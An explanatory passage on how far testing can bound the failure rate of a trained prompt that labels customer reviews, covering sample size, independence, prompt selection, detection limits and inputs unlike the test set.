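Testing can put an upper bound on how often a prompt fails, but it can't show that the prompt never fails. If a prompt fails on a fraction f of reviews, the chance that n independent test reviews all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. With f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher f. So if the shop tests 3,000 reviews and finds no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1% at 95% confidence.

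| Test reviews, no failures | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many reviews. A single failure in 3,000 raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the shop receives 100,000 reviews a year, a bound of 0.1% still allows up to 100 failures a year on average.

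The test reviews also have to be independent. If the shop runs 30 reviews through the model 100 times each, it has 3,000 results but only 30 reviews. If every result passes, the upper bound on the share of new reviews that cause trouble is about 10%, not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent reviews would give. If the program always picks the most probable token, the repeats add almost nothing because they give the same answer each time.

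Choosing a prompt by its test result weakens the bound too. Suppose the shop trains ten prompts that each fail on 0.1% of reviews. If their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes all 3,000 tests. The shop should pick a prompt first and then test it on new reviews. It has to test again if it retrains the prompt, changes the model or alters how the program chooses tokens, because the bound applies only to the combination it tested.

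The tests count only failures that a person or program detects. A program can reliably spot a label that isn't permitted, but deciding whether a label is right usually takes a person. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong labels, the true bound is twice the calculated one.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to reviews like those in the test, and it can be meaningless for other kinds. In Janusko and colleagues' study, most of the trained prompts put more than 94% of replies within one point of the human rating on data like their training data. On a different collection of texts, the best prompt for toxicity reached 78%. The bound also doesn't cover a customer who writes a review to fool the labeller, since such reviews may be very rare in a random sample and common in an attack. Reading the vectors won't provide the missing guarantee, because, as Zhang and colleagues showed, the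 word nearest to a vector doesn't reveal what the vector has learned.

Testing can give certainty when the inputs come from a short fixed list, such as the options in a drop-down menu. The shop can run the model on every input, store the answers, and look them up instead of running the model again, so customers never see an untested output. This doesn't work for free-text reviews, because they don't come from a fixed list.
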